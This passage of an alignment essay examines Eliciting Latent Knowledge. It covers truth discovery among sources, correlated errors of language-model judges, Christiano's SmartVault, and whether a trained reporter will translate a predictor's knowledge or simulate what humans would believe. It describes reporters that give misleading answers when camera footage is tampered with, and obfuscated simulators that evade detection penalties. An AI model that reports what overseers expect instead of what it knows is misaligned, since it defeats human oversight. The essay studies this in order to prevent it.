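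Researchers in different fields have read nearly the same equations both ways. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed, infers a hidden answer key from people's answers while grading each person against it, as *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) explains. In its first version, the General Condorcet Model, a person either knows the answer or guesses. Someone who knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will match the key 90% of the time, like the people in the example. But the key is a culture's shared answer. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* defines it as the answer that most people give, and *The Interval Consensus Model* recommends the theory for questions whose correct answer is unknown or varies between groups. Computer scientists working on "truth discovery",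 the problem of finding correct values among conflicting sources, infer a very similar variable and treat it as the truth.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) explains that to learn anything from a vote, we need to know how people would have voted if the answer had been different, and the reports don't include this. For example, a clue in favour of "yes" might reach 80% of people if the right answer is "yes" and 70% if it is "no". Anyone who sees the clue should lean towards "yes", since it is more common when "yes" is right, so most people answer "yes" either way. We would need the same information to learn anything from the sugar poll.

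Their remedy is to ask people how they expect others to vote, and to choose the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know the capital is Harrisburg can also expect many others to get it wrong. An earlier paper of theirs proved that, under these assumptions, votes alone cannot identify the right answer even if everyone reasons perfectly, but votes and predictions together can under certain conditions. Ordinary text contains some of these predictions. An author who writes "contrary to popular belief" gives both an answer and a prediction of what others would say. That breaks the tie between (b) and (c) a little, provided that people who write such phrases are right more often than the people they correct.

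### Three measurements per claim

Suppose a model already has a popular-belief variable, and popular belief is correct on 80% of the claims. Each claim also comes with three measurements, such as the results of three trials. Each measurement is right 95% of the time, whatever people believe, and the three err independently.

Without a truth variable, the model can predict each measurement from popular belief. The two agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

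$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77.$$

A result that is 77% predictable costs 0.78 bits, so three cost 2.33.

With a truth variable, the model first encodes whether popular belief is right about the claim, which takes 0.72 bits, the entropy of an 80/20 split. Each measurement then takes 0.29 bits, because it matches the truth 95% of the time. The total is 0.72 + 3 × 0.29, or 1.58 bits when computed before rounding. The best code takes 1.55 bits, because the truth can usually be inferred from the measurements alone. The truth variable saves 0.79 bits per claim. If it adds 10,000 bits to the model, the savings offset that after about 12,700 claims.

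The saving depends on how many measurements there are:

| Measurements per claim | Bits from popular belief alone | Bits with a truth variable | Saving | Claims needed to repay 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | never |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 28,400 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.55 | 0.79 | 12,700 |

A truth variable saves no bits on a single measurement, however accurate, because there is no second measurement for it to help predict. It saves more bits than it takes to specify only where several observations depend on the truth in ways that popular belief does not explain.

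A truth variable also saves few bits where people are nearly always right. If popular belief were correct on 99% of claims, three measurements would save only about 0.04 bits, and the crossover would move to roughly 266,000 claims. Nearly all of the variable's savings come from claims that people get wrong, which are also the claims where it matters whether a model confuses what is true with what people say.

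The sugar claim is one of these, and it has far more than three measurements. If the 23 studies in the 1995 meta-analysis were each 95% reliable, with independent errors, a truth variable would save about 10.6 bits on their results. That is a large saving for one claim, but far less than the machinery's 10,000 bits. To make up the difference, a predictor would have to use the same machinery for thousands of claims, which is plausible if facts, trials and beliefs are related in much the same way for sugar as for vitamins or vaccines.

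Two difficulties remain even when a truth variable saves bits. The first concerns claims that nobody has measured. A model may have learned its truth variable from tested claims, but for an untested claim its only evidence is popular belief, unless the claim is connected to tested ones. In the example, it should then give the popular answer with 80% confidence. Someone who asked "is X true?" would get the same answer as from a collapsed model, but with a more accurate level of doubt, and the model could revise its answer when a measurement arrives.

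The second is that measurements can share errors too. If the sweetener placebos in the sugar trials also disturb children, the trials could agree for a reason unrelated to sugar. The hidden variable that compresses their results would then stand for "what sweetener-controlled trials find". If a variable predicts the trials better than popular belief does, that is evidence that it follows something other than opinion, but other kinds of evidence have to agree with it before we can call that something the truth.

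### What a truth variable saves with more sources, and what reliability costs

The strongest reason to expect model (c) to need the fewest bits is that one fact can explain many sources, an assumption that Bengio and colleagues also make for Scientist AI. If each claim in the first example had 20 reports instead of five, the shared cause would save 9.6 bits per claim instead of 1.70, enough to offset 10,000 bits after about 1,040 claims. Each new source adds about half a bit to the saving per claim, while the cause takes only one bit to state. However, extra testimony strengthens the case for popular belief as the shared cause just as much as it does for truth. The additional sources favour (c) over (b) only if they have their own access to the facts.

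Sources also differ in reliability, and the model needs bits to record the differences. Suppose sources are right 75% of the time on average and one of them is right 90% of the time. A model that has the right answers but gives this source the average reliability uses 0.57 bits on each of its reports instead of 0.47. If a reliability takes seven bits to write down, like the coin's bias earlier, the better estimate needs 67 reports to save as many bits as it uses. A coarse scale with four levels takes two bits and needs about 19 reports to save them. Much of the text about sugar comes from people who write about it once, so a model would do better to learn the reliability of whole groups, such as parents or dietitians. Model (b) similarly has to record how closely each source follows popular belief, and model (c) needs a second set of figures for the sources that have some independent access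 to the truth.

### Copying

If one source writes a report and four others copy it exactly, a model that represents who copies whom needs one bit to encode all five reports. Adding a truth variable then saves no bits, because copying already explains why the reports agree. A model that does not represent the copying may mistakenly treat the five reports as independent evidence.

In a small example from *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), five websites list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sites copy from a third. Voting among the three original sites finds the correct employer for four researchers and ties on the fifth. When the two copiers also vote, the copied errors get the most votes for three researchers.

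Their method detects copying mainly from shared mistakes. In their main experiment, a copier copies 80% of its values and each item has 100 possible wrong values. Under these settings, two independent sources that are each 80% accurate give the same wrong value 0.04% of the time. If one copies the other, they do so 16% of the time, about 400 times as often. A shared correct value is only 1.2 times as likely under copying, so it is very weak evidence of copying. Yes-or-no claims have only one wrong answer, which reduces the factor for a shared mistake from 400 to 4.2, so two blogs that both wrongly blame sugar may well have made the error independently.

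Dong and colleagues tested the method by using it to find each book's authors from 24,364 listings of computer-science books at 877 online bookshops. On 100 books checked against their covers, voting got 71% right. Accounting for each shop's accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. So a model of how sources come to say what they say can be worth the extra bits, but it can need a lot of them. Among 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, the method found 508 that were probably dependent, and just listing those pairs takes around 1,900 bits. The average shop had only 28 listings, which at the rate above is too few to save the seven bits needed to state its reliability.

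Author lists are also a favourable case, because a book's cover shows the correct list and there are many different ways to get the list wrong. To detect shared mistakes, the method uses its own current estimate of the truth to identify which values are mistakes. That estimate can be wrong in exactly the cases where many sources share an error.

### Shared misconceptions

Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying, because they learned from the same material or reason in the same way. Kohli (2026) measured the effect for AI systems in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the number of independent votes that $k$ models are worth is

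$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on less than one item and unanimous answers to be right 99.99% of the time.

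Kohli defined the correct answer to each item as whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. That is reasonable for judgments about ordinary language, but it treats popular opinion as truth, so the error figures omit misconceptions that the models share with people.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows how shared errors affect a hidden variable meant to represent the truth. The study collected answers from 13 AI agents to 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Six ran on the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and were right less than half the time. Four ran on versions of a stronger model, Qwen2.5, and were right 76 to 83% of the time. A simple majority vote got 62.4% of the questions right.

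The Dawid–Skene method, a standard technique from 1979, was right on only 50.0% of the questions. It works roughly like model (c), finding the hidden answers and source accuracies that make the observed answers most probable, and so encodable in the fewest bits. On 98.8% of the questions, it inferred the most common answer among the six Llama agents, the largest group that tended to agree, and that answer was right 47% of the time. In effect, its hidden variable represented "what Llama 3.2 says", which shows the ambiguity between (b) and (c) in real data. On simulated agents with independent errors, the method was right 99.2% of the time, against 97.8% for majority vote, so the Llama agents' shared errors caused its poor result.

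Berti-Equille's method counts agents that share a base model as roughly one vote, which raised accuracy to 71.6%. But this correction hurts accuracy when the largest group is the best informed. When Berti-Equille added ten slightly corrupted copies of the strongest agent, majority vote's accuracy rose to 80.8%, while the method's stayed at 71 to 72% because it discounted the copies. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes the same weakness in copy detection, which stops helping when sources copy from a good source.

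Berti-Equille tested whether two statistics that can be computed without the correct answers could predict which case applies, using 2,852 combinations of agents and questions. Across all the benchmarks combined, both did about as well as guessing. The level of agreement did not distinguish the cases either, since the agents agreed about equally on MMLU, where the correction helped, and on TruthfulQA, a test built from popular misconceptions, where it did not.

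A few correct answers helped much more. With 20 labelled questions, choosing the agent that did best on them gave 80.5% on MMLU, better than any way of combining the agents without labels. The agents were fairly small models, and the ranking of methods depends on which agents are in the pool, but the result fits the arithmetic. Labels depend on the truth independently of what the sources say, and no analysis of agreement among the sources can supply that information.

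A more elaborate model can give quality and shared bias separate hidden variables. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) do this in *CARE* for panels of language models that grade other models' answers, and report up to 26.8% less error than existing ways of combining the grades. Their method can recover several hidden factors from the grades, but it needs a further assumption to decide which one is quality. By default it picks the factor that accounts for the most shared variation among the judges, which could easily be popular belief if the testimony is full of popular misconceptions. They also suggest picking the factor whose influence is spread most broadly across the judges, which could again be popular belief, or using a small set of items that people have rated, which brings in evidence from outside the panel. *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016)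 similarly uses the word "diabetes" as an anchor to fix the meaning of a hidden topic in medical records. The word "true" would make a poor anchor, because people write it about whatever they believe.

Better anchors for a predictor trained on text would be passages whose content depends on the world regardless of what the author thinks, such as the output shown below a program's code or a log of arrival times. The web has a great many of these, which is a reason to doubt that premise 2 holds for a large text corpus as a whole. But not all of them are reliable. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) studied stock prices and flight times in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* because they expected the data to be fairly clean, but they found that websites often contradicted one another and that some were quite inaccurate.

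## Predicting the human answer or translating the model's knowledge: which is simpler

Even if a truth variable saves enough bits and the predictor has one, someone still has to train a reporter to read it out, and the reporter could instead work out what people would say. Premise 2 then becomes a claim about reporters, that the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator.

There are two different arguments for this claim. Paul Christiano made one in 2021 that assumes the predictor already contains a good model of people. That December, Christiano and colleagues gave another that doesn't need this assumption.

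### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI includes a predictor, which takes the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of the video that would follow. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

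Some actions produce a video that looks fine even though the diamond is missing. For example, a thief might cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place, and the screen might tear a week later. A predictor that correctly forecasts the tear must represent the screen somewhere in its internal state, but an owner who watches only the first few days of video sees nothing wrong.

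The owner could trust a reporter that answered "is the diamond in the room?" from that internal state. People can only supply training answers for situations they understand, so the obvious method is to train the reporter on simple plans, where the video makes what happened clear, and hope that it also answers correctly about complicated ones.

To specify what the two reporters compute, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, and a probability for each value of a variable given the values of the variables it depends on. Inference means fixing the observed variables and calculating how probable each value of the others is.

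The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond, then sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and does inference in the human's net. Its answer is what a person would conclude from watching the video, so it is wrong whenever the video is misleading, even if the simulator has no goal of pleasing people.

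Better training answers rule out some reporters that predict the human answer, but not all of them. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the watchers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that does more thorough inference in the human's net, and checks for every trick a person could have thought of, would get them right. It would still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could help the labellers recognise more tricks but wouldn't remove this limit, because gradient descent may give the predictor knowledge more efficiently than any assisted human can acquire it. If the training answers can't distinguish a reporter that predicts the human answer from one that translates the model's knowledge, something else, such as simplicity, will determine which one training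 produces.

### When the predictor already contains people

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives two reasons why a reporter might simulate people. First, people make predictable mistakes in their labels, which a simulator can copy. Second, an AI whose task requires predicting people already has the machinery to do so and can reuse it to answer questions, whereas it may have to build something new to put its own model of the world into words.

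Christiano illustrated the second reason with invented numbers. Suppose the world model takes $N$ bits, say a trillion, and includes people. A simulator might need only 1,000 more bits to point to the part of this model that represents the answer a person will enter into the dataset. A translator might need 10,000 more bits to specify how words correspond to the model's variables. The totals are $N$ + 1,000 bits for the simulator and $N$ + 10,000 for the translator.

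The 9,000-bit difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but it alone determines which reporter is simpler, because both need the same $N$ bits. Under a prior that gives a model of $K$ bits a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the simulator starts out $2^{9{,}000}$ times as probable as the translator. Labels that both fit perfectly don't change that ratio.

Translation adds complexity here because the translator specifies what English words mean, even though a model of English speakers already contains much of that information. But it is not obvious why the translator can't reuse it. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with Christiano, considers this reuse very plausible, in which case the simulator would have no advantage.

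The same post gives two cases where this would fail. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, it contains nothing like a dictionary for the translator to borrow. If it represents them as reasoning in language, with typical human errors, the simplest way to borrow their language may be to copy the errors too. For instance, a model of how parents use the word "hyperactive" includes their tendency to apply it to children who have just eaten birthday cake. A translator that took its definition from this model would answer the sugar question much as the parents do.

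### Two heads that have to agree

Christiano's remedy was to make the translator's 10,000 bits save at least as many bits elsewhere, using the fact that a condition can shorten a description. An arbitrary string of 100 bits takes 100 bits to send. If the receiver knows that the string passes a test which only one string in 1,024 passes, 90 bits are enough, because the sender only has to pick it out from the strings that pass.

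In the proposal, a model has two output heads, a simulator and a translator, and its description has two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes $N/2$ + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest, including the people, on the condition that the two heads give the same answers on a carefully labelled training set.

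Hardly any possible people would satisfy this condition, since they have to use language in just the way the translator does. If a random model of people is as likely to get language right as a random translator, the probability is $2^{-10{,}000}$, and the condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is

$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000,$$

the same as for the simulator alone. The description now specifies language once, in the translator, and gets the people's use of it almost for free.

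A preference for short descriptions is not enough to obtain this saving in practice. A short program could contain both heads and an instruction to search for people who make them agree, but it would have to repeat that enormous search every time it answered a question. Christiano therefore moved the search into training.

Christiano says the method can at best make translating the model's knowledge as simple as predicting the human answer. The heads can always be made to agree more crudely, by copying the translator into the part of the model that describes people. That takes 10,000 bits, so the condition can't save more than that.

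To break the tie, Christiano added a more careful labelling process that catches some of the ordinary labellers' mistakes. Suppose simulating this process takes 2,000 bits. The head that gives the final answers has to fit the corrected labels, so it can no longer be the 1,000-bit simulator. A model with a translator as that head and the 1,000-bit simulator as the other still takes $N$ + 1,000 bits, while a model that simulates the careful process takes $N$ + 2,000. The model with the translator is therefore simpler by 1,000 bits, although Christiano admitted that the assumptions behind this were somewhat heroic.

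*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* finds serious problems even with the tie. A rival model without a translator can use the condition to require something else, such as that the world model contain no contradictions, or that it predict one part of each training input from the rest. Few world models meet such a requirement, so the rival needs fewer bits to specify its trillion-bit world model, and the possible saving there is far larger than on 10,000 bits of language. A model with a translator can add the same requirement. But if the requirement already determines most of how people talk, agreement between the heads saves few additional bits, and the translator takes more bits to specify than it saves.

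Requiring agreement on all possible inputs, not just the training data, rules out some of these rivals. But the requirement then has to exempt questions that people can't understand, so a model of people who understand nothing satisfies it trivially. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to that version.

I would not take the failure of the proposal as support for premise 2, though.

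The 9,000-bit gap disappeared once the description covered language before people, so the gap came partly from the order in which Christiano counted the bits.

### When the reporter needs its own model of people

Christiano and colleagues later dropped the assumption that a reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people. At first this seems to favour translation. The simulator now has to contain everything a person believes about how the world works, plus a method of inference, while the translator needs only definitions of human concepts in terms of the predictor's variables. If the reporter answers just one question, such as where the diamond is, the translator needs only a few definitions, but the simulator still needs nearly the whole human model.

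However, the human model has a fixed size, while the translator may grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world as rigid bodies, then others that use molecules, atoms and fields. At each step, the definition of "a person in the room" gets longer, while a person watching the video reasons as before. For a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler than the translator. They concede that the example is not very realistic, and that the progression can't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity.

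They also work through a more exact case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. The people see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and they know a few kinds of object by their behaviour, such as one that moves diagonally and one that flickers. To answer questions about these objects, a translator has to contain the cell pattern of each, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly.

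Suppose there are five kinds of object and each cell of a pattern takes one bit. For patterns of $n$ cells, the translator's list takes $5n$ bits. If the human model takes 10,000 bits (again an invented figure), the translator is shorter for patterns of fewer than 2,000 cells and longer for larger ones.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of one bit per cell. A large pattern with a regular structure has a short description, so translating it would take few bits. A predictor that deals with large objects all the time might also have variables for them, which the translator could use. The argument therefore works only if the predictor's concepts get further from human ones as it grows. If it grows by learning about more vaults in the same terms as before, the definition of "diamond" doesn't need to get longer.

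The two arguments also apply to different systems. If simulation is simpler because the predictor already models people, it should lose this advantage in a predictor of, say, ocean currents. If it is simpler because translation grows more complex, it could still be simpler there. Christiano and colleagues chose to work on the second possibility because stopping a reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people would not stop it from learning its own. For a language model, the reuse argument seems more relevant, since the model was trained to predict what people write.

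### Penalties on other things than length

If a preference for short reporters can select the simulator, trainers could penalize something other than length. For each penalty they consider, Christiano and colleagues look for a predictor that would cause the penalty to still select a bad reporter. The predictor only has to be possible, not likely, because they want a method that works in the worst case.

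Penalizing computation time looks promising because a simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while a translator can look the answer up. But looking it up also gets slower as the predictor grows. In a net with $10^{13}$ variables, almost any question might involve a great many of them.

But the translator has an advantage that may grow as well. Inference takes a lot of computation because there are so many combinations of values to consider, with about a billion for just 30 yes-or-no variables. The predictor has already done this inference to forecast the video, and a translator can reuse the result, while the simulator has to do inference again in the human's net. If the training questions required harder inference, the translator would save more computation.

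One objection to the penalty is that the training questions may not require difficult inference. Some inference is too hard for anyone, such as reading a well-encrypted message, but then the translator can't answer either, so it has no advantage. The penalty works only if the training set has questions that are hard to answer from the video, easy for a system that has already worked out what happened, and still answerable by the people who label them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

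Another penalty applies to reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait for the full video, in case the screen tears and reveals the theft. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet determined. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so will be faster than an honest one, but it will be wrong if the thief then takes the diamond.

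A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might compare variable 38 with variable 187 to find out whether there is a diamond, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. The simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors, and trainers could penalize it for that. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check is simple if the predictor has a short description, as it might if it applied a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

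Finally, trainers could compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose some innocent-looking feature of a plan gives a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief. A translator reports these two probabilities and treats the events as independent. A person who doesn't understand the feature sees an intact diamond half the time and finds the two explanations equally likely, so a simulator reports a 25% chance of each and almost no chance of both. That strong negative correlation would reveal the simulator. A bad reporter could search for such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. The work this takes depends mostly on the size of the human model, so for a very large predictor it could still take less work than translating, but Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this far from watertight.

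### Obfuscated simulators

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) describe 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000.

One group of proposals tried to recognise the simulator by what it contains. A reporter that does inference in a model of human beliefs should also be useful for predicting people in other ways, so trainers could penalise any reporter that another network can easily turn into a predictor of human behaviour. An obfuscated simulator would pass this test. Cryptographers think it is probably possible to rewrite a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can extract anything useful from its workings. Obfuscation makes the simulator somewhat longer and slower, but if it was originally much shorter and faster than a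 translator, it would still be shorter and faster.

Two entrants suggested a stronger version of the penalty on working with many predictors, which also penalizes reporters that would work with many predictors after a small change. This catches a simulator with a simple check for the right predictor, since removing the check is a small change. But the same trick still works if the check is obfuscated, because removing it can then be harder than learning a new simulator from scratch.

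Another proposal was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, and to penalize only the change from each reporter to the next. For a weak predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer. After that, updating the translator might always require a smaller change than switching to simulation. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common view among machine learning researchers that a system which learns honesty early will keep it. The proposal could fail if the predictor develops a second way of modelling the world, as when a predictor that tracks moving objects in the Game of Life begins to track cells. The translator would then need a new set of definitions all at once, and adding a simulator for the new part could be a smaller change.

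Many of these counterexamples assume that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. They show that a penalty would not overcome a large advantage, but they are not evidence that the advantage exists. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether there was any fundamental difficulty, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

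For practical use, they suggested training many reporters with different penalties and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A penalty that works for only some predictors is still useful, because a single translator among the reporters is enough to flag the plan.

### Does the predictor's size limit the translator's?

Christiano has suggested that the predictor keeps the translator small, which would weaken the argument that translation grows. In the ELK report, a predictor counts as knowing a fact, roughly, if some feature of its computation tracks the fact and helps it predict better. A translator that reports only such facts might never need to be more complex than the part of the predictor that uses them, plus an amount that depends on the human's model.

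One objection is that a predictor can represent where the diamond is and where the walls are without computing whether the diamond is inside them. The translator then has to compute that itself, which could take many steps for some questions. For any one question that has an answer, we can put a limit on this work by breaking the question into simpler ones until we can read the answer to each from the predictor's state. No such limit covers a translator that has to answer every possible question, though the owner of a vault may only need answers to a few.

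Even a firm limit would not decide which reporter is simpler. If a translator never takes more than 0.1% of the predictor's bits, it could still take a billion bits when the predictor has a trillion. Training it would add little to the compute the whole system needs, which would help make a solution to ELK practical. But if the translator takes the full billion bits and a simulator takes 100 million, a preference for short reporters still selects the simulator. Premise 2 depends on how the translator's size compares with the human model's, not with the predictor's.

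The result could change if the translator's description also helped to describe the predictor. Given the human model, a list of how its concepts correspond to the predictor's variables reveals a lot about the predictor, so describing the translator and predictor together may take barely more bits than describing the predictor alone. This is the reasoning behind the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, and it resembles the saving in the two-headed proposal. Christiano and colleagues think the approach has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they take to be the typical case. The possible saving is small if the predictor's description is already very short.

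### What if the predictor already has the concept?

Both arguments assume that translation takes many bits. In the easiest case, though, the predictor has a single unit that is active when the diamond is in the room, and translating only requires identifying that unit, which takes about 30 bits if there are a billion units.

Predicting the human answer can be just as simple as translation. Christiano and colleagues note that there might also be a unit for whether a *person thinks* the diamond is in the room, and pointing to that one takes 30 bits too. Neither reporter then needs a dictionary or its own model of people, so they are equally simple. Similarly, a predictor that has learned from both parents' reports and controlled trials might have one variable for whether sugar makes children hyperactive and another for whether people believe it does. When two reporters differ in complexity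 by close to zero bits, a few labels on questions where they disagree can decide which one training selects, so the accuracy of those labels matters a great deal.

We have reason to expect language models' concepts to match ours fairly well, because people write in human concepts and a model that uses them can predict the text more easily. We have less reason to expect this match to last indefinitely. With unlimited computation, the best way to predict what happens in a room would be to simulate its molecules, and the simulation would not use the concept "diamond". The match could therefore improve up to some level of ability and then get worse. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues could recognise some of the structure inside language models but not most of it, and they thought models might become either easier or harder to understand. Finding out how well the concepts of today's models match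 ours requires tests on trained networks.

### How this differs from the shortcut experiments

The simulator has something in common with the digit that networks used as a shortcut in place of the photograph. If the labels contain no mistakes, gradient starvation could also stop a reporter from learning to translate.

In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the digit and the photograph competed inside one network, which had to learn both from scratch. The main difference here is that a reporter is added to a predictor that is already trained. The predictor learned to represent the screen and the theft because forecasting the video required it, so a translator doesn't have to learn them again.

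The choice then depends on how easily the reporter can extract each variable from the predictor's state. Hermann and colleagues found that networks over-relied on a feature when it was much more prominent than another. If this holds for reporters, they should favour whichever variable has the larger effect on the predictor's internal activity, and that depends on what the predictor forecasts. In the SmartVault it forecasts video, and a person's opinion of the video may not appear anywhere. A language model forecasts what a person would write, so the simulator's answer is already available at the output. Simulation therefore looks more likely in a language model than in the vault, for a reason that has little to do with the length of anyone's world model.

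Training the predictor and reporter together also removes the separation, because the reporter's errors then change the predictor too, and features again compete inside one network. Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter trained this way will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people.

The shortcut results also come from controlled experiments, whereas nobody has measured the 1,000 and 10,000 bits or found the size of predictor at which translation becomes longer than simulation. An experiment could come close by training a predictor on a world whose true state the experimenter knows, freezing the predictor, and training reporters on labels from people who see only part of that world. It would then test the reporters in situations where these people are wrong, the only kind of case that the owner of a real vault can't label.

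## How predictable human mistakes favour the model of human answers

Simplicity can decide between two reporters only if both fit the labels equally well. This is premise 1, and the 2021 bit counts rely on it. But the people who write the labels make mistakes, and a model of people can predict some of them. The human simulator then fits the labels better than the direct translator, and with enough labels, a learner that weighs fit against description length will choose the simulator even if it is more complex.

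### The price of a mistake

Suppose, purely for illustration, that translation is 9,000 bits cheaper than simulation, the reverse of Christiano's figures. People answer 1% of the training questions wrongly, and the simulator can predict every one of these mistakes, so it needs no extra bits to encode the labels. The translator knows the truth but not where people will miss it. The best it can do is give its own answer a probability of 99%, which costs

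$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

per label. By the crossover formula, the simulator has the shorter total description after 9,000/0.081, or about 111,000 labels. By then people have made about 1,100 mistakes, at a cost to the translator of roughly eight bits each.

If people are wrong on only 0.1% of the questions, the crossover moves to about 789,000 labels. If they are wrong on 1% but half of the mistakes are random, it moves to about 254,000. If all the mistakes are random, they penalise both reporters equally, and the translator stays ahead however many labels there are.

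The simulator can gain an advantage even if people are always right. Christiano and colleagues point out that when training rewards exact imitation, any arbitrariness in how people answer helps the simulator. If every answer has two equally good wordings, and the simulator can predict which one the labeller will choose, the translator loses one bit per label. In the example, 9,000 labels would then be enough to favour the simulator.

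The reporter that wins need not be a complete human simulator, though. Another reporter could translate and then adjust its answers to match one kind of mistake, such as by answering "yes" whenever someone asks about sugar and hyperactivity. If all the mistakes in the example were of one kind and the adjustment took 500 bits, this reporter would beat the plain translator after about 6,200 labels. The simulator would never beat this reporter, because it would be 8,500 bits longer and fit the labels no better. A full simulator wins only if people's mistakes are so varied that a list of adjustments is longer than a model of the people who make them. We therefore have good reason to expect a reporter to repeat the mistakes in its training labels, but weaker reason to expect it to simulate people in general.

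### Which mistakes a network copies

Networks tolerate a lot of random noise in their labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites earlier work by Rolnick and colleagues, in which networks still generalized when wrong labels outnumbered right ones, although they needed more data. With ten classes, the right label can be in the minority overall and still be the most common single label for each kind of picture, so the best prediction of the label is still the truth. But when most people give the same wrong answer, as 75% did in the sugar poll, the best prediction of the label is that wrong answer.

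*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, compared predictable and random mistakes. The student was a linear classifier that read the internal features of a GPT-4-family model as it processed science questions. Its labels came from a weaker classifier that saw only some of those features, so the student could in principle reproduce every mistake in the labels. The student did little better than the weaker classifier, and it agreed with the labels more often than the labels were right.

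The experimenters then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random noise to the supervisor's labels. The student averaged out the random mistakes but kept the predictable ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the noise.

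They also tested whole language models, and made imitation trivial by ending every question with a sentence in which the user gave the supervisor's answer as their own opinion. Without that sentence, the student closed about 20% of the gap between its supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, or about 80% with an extra loss term that favours confident answers. With it, the figures fell to 0.2% and 4.6%.

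This is an extreme case, because real labellers don't write their answer into the question. In the main experiments, the strongest students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than weaker students did. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models automatically become better simulators of whoever labels their data. But those supervisors were small language models, and human mistakes may be much easier to predict for a model trained on a large part of what people have written.

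Some evidence also comes from labels that nobody designed to be predictable. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a network learned from a language model's labels to find names in text. Of the names the network missed, 79% were in places where the language model also made an error. Some of these names may be hard for any system to find, so the figure may overstate how much the network copied the language model's errors. Plausible mistakes in a prompt's examples also reduce accuracy more than random ones. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that mislabelling 30% of the examples lowered accuracy by 7.0 percentage points when the wrong labels were close to the right ones, and by 3.9 points when they were random.

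The length of training also affects how many human mistakes a network copies. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on labels from human annotators, 39.4% of which were wrong. After two passes through the data, a network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels, almost exactly the share that were wrong. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%. Stopping early would have kept the network from copying most of the wrong labels, because it learned what most pictures of a class have in common before it learned the exceptions. Stopping early would not prevent it from learning a misconception that most labellers share, because that misconception would be part of the common pattern.

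### What Friedl and colleagues prove

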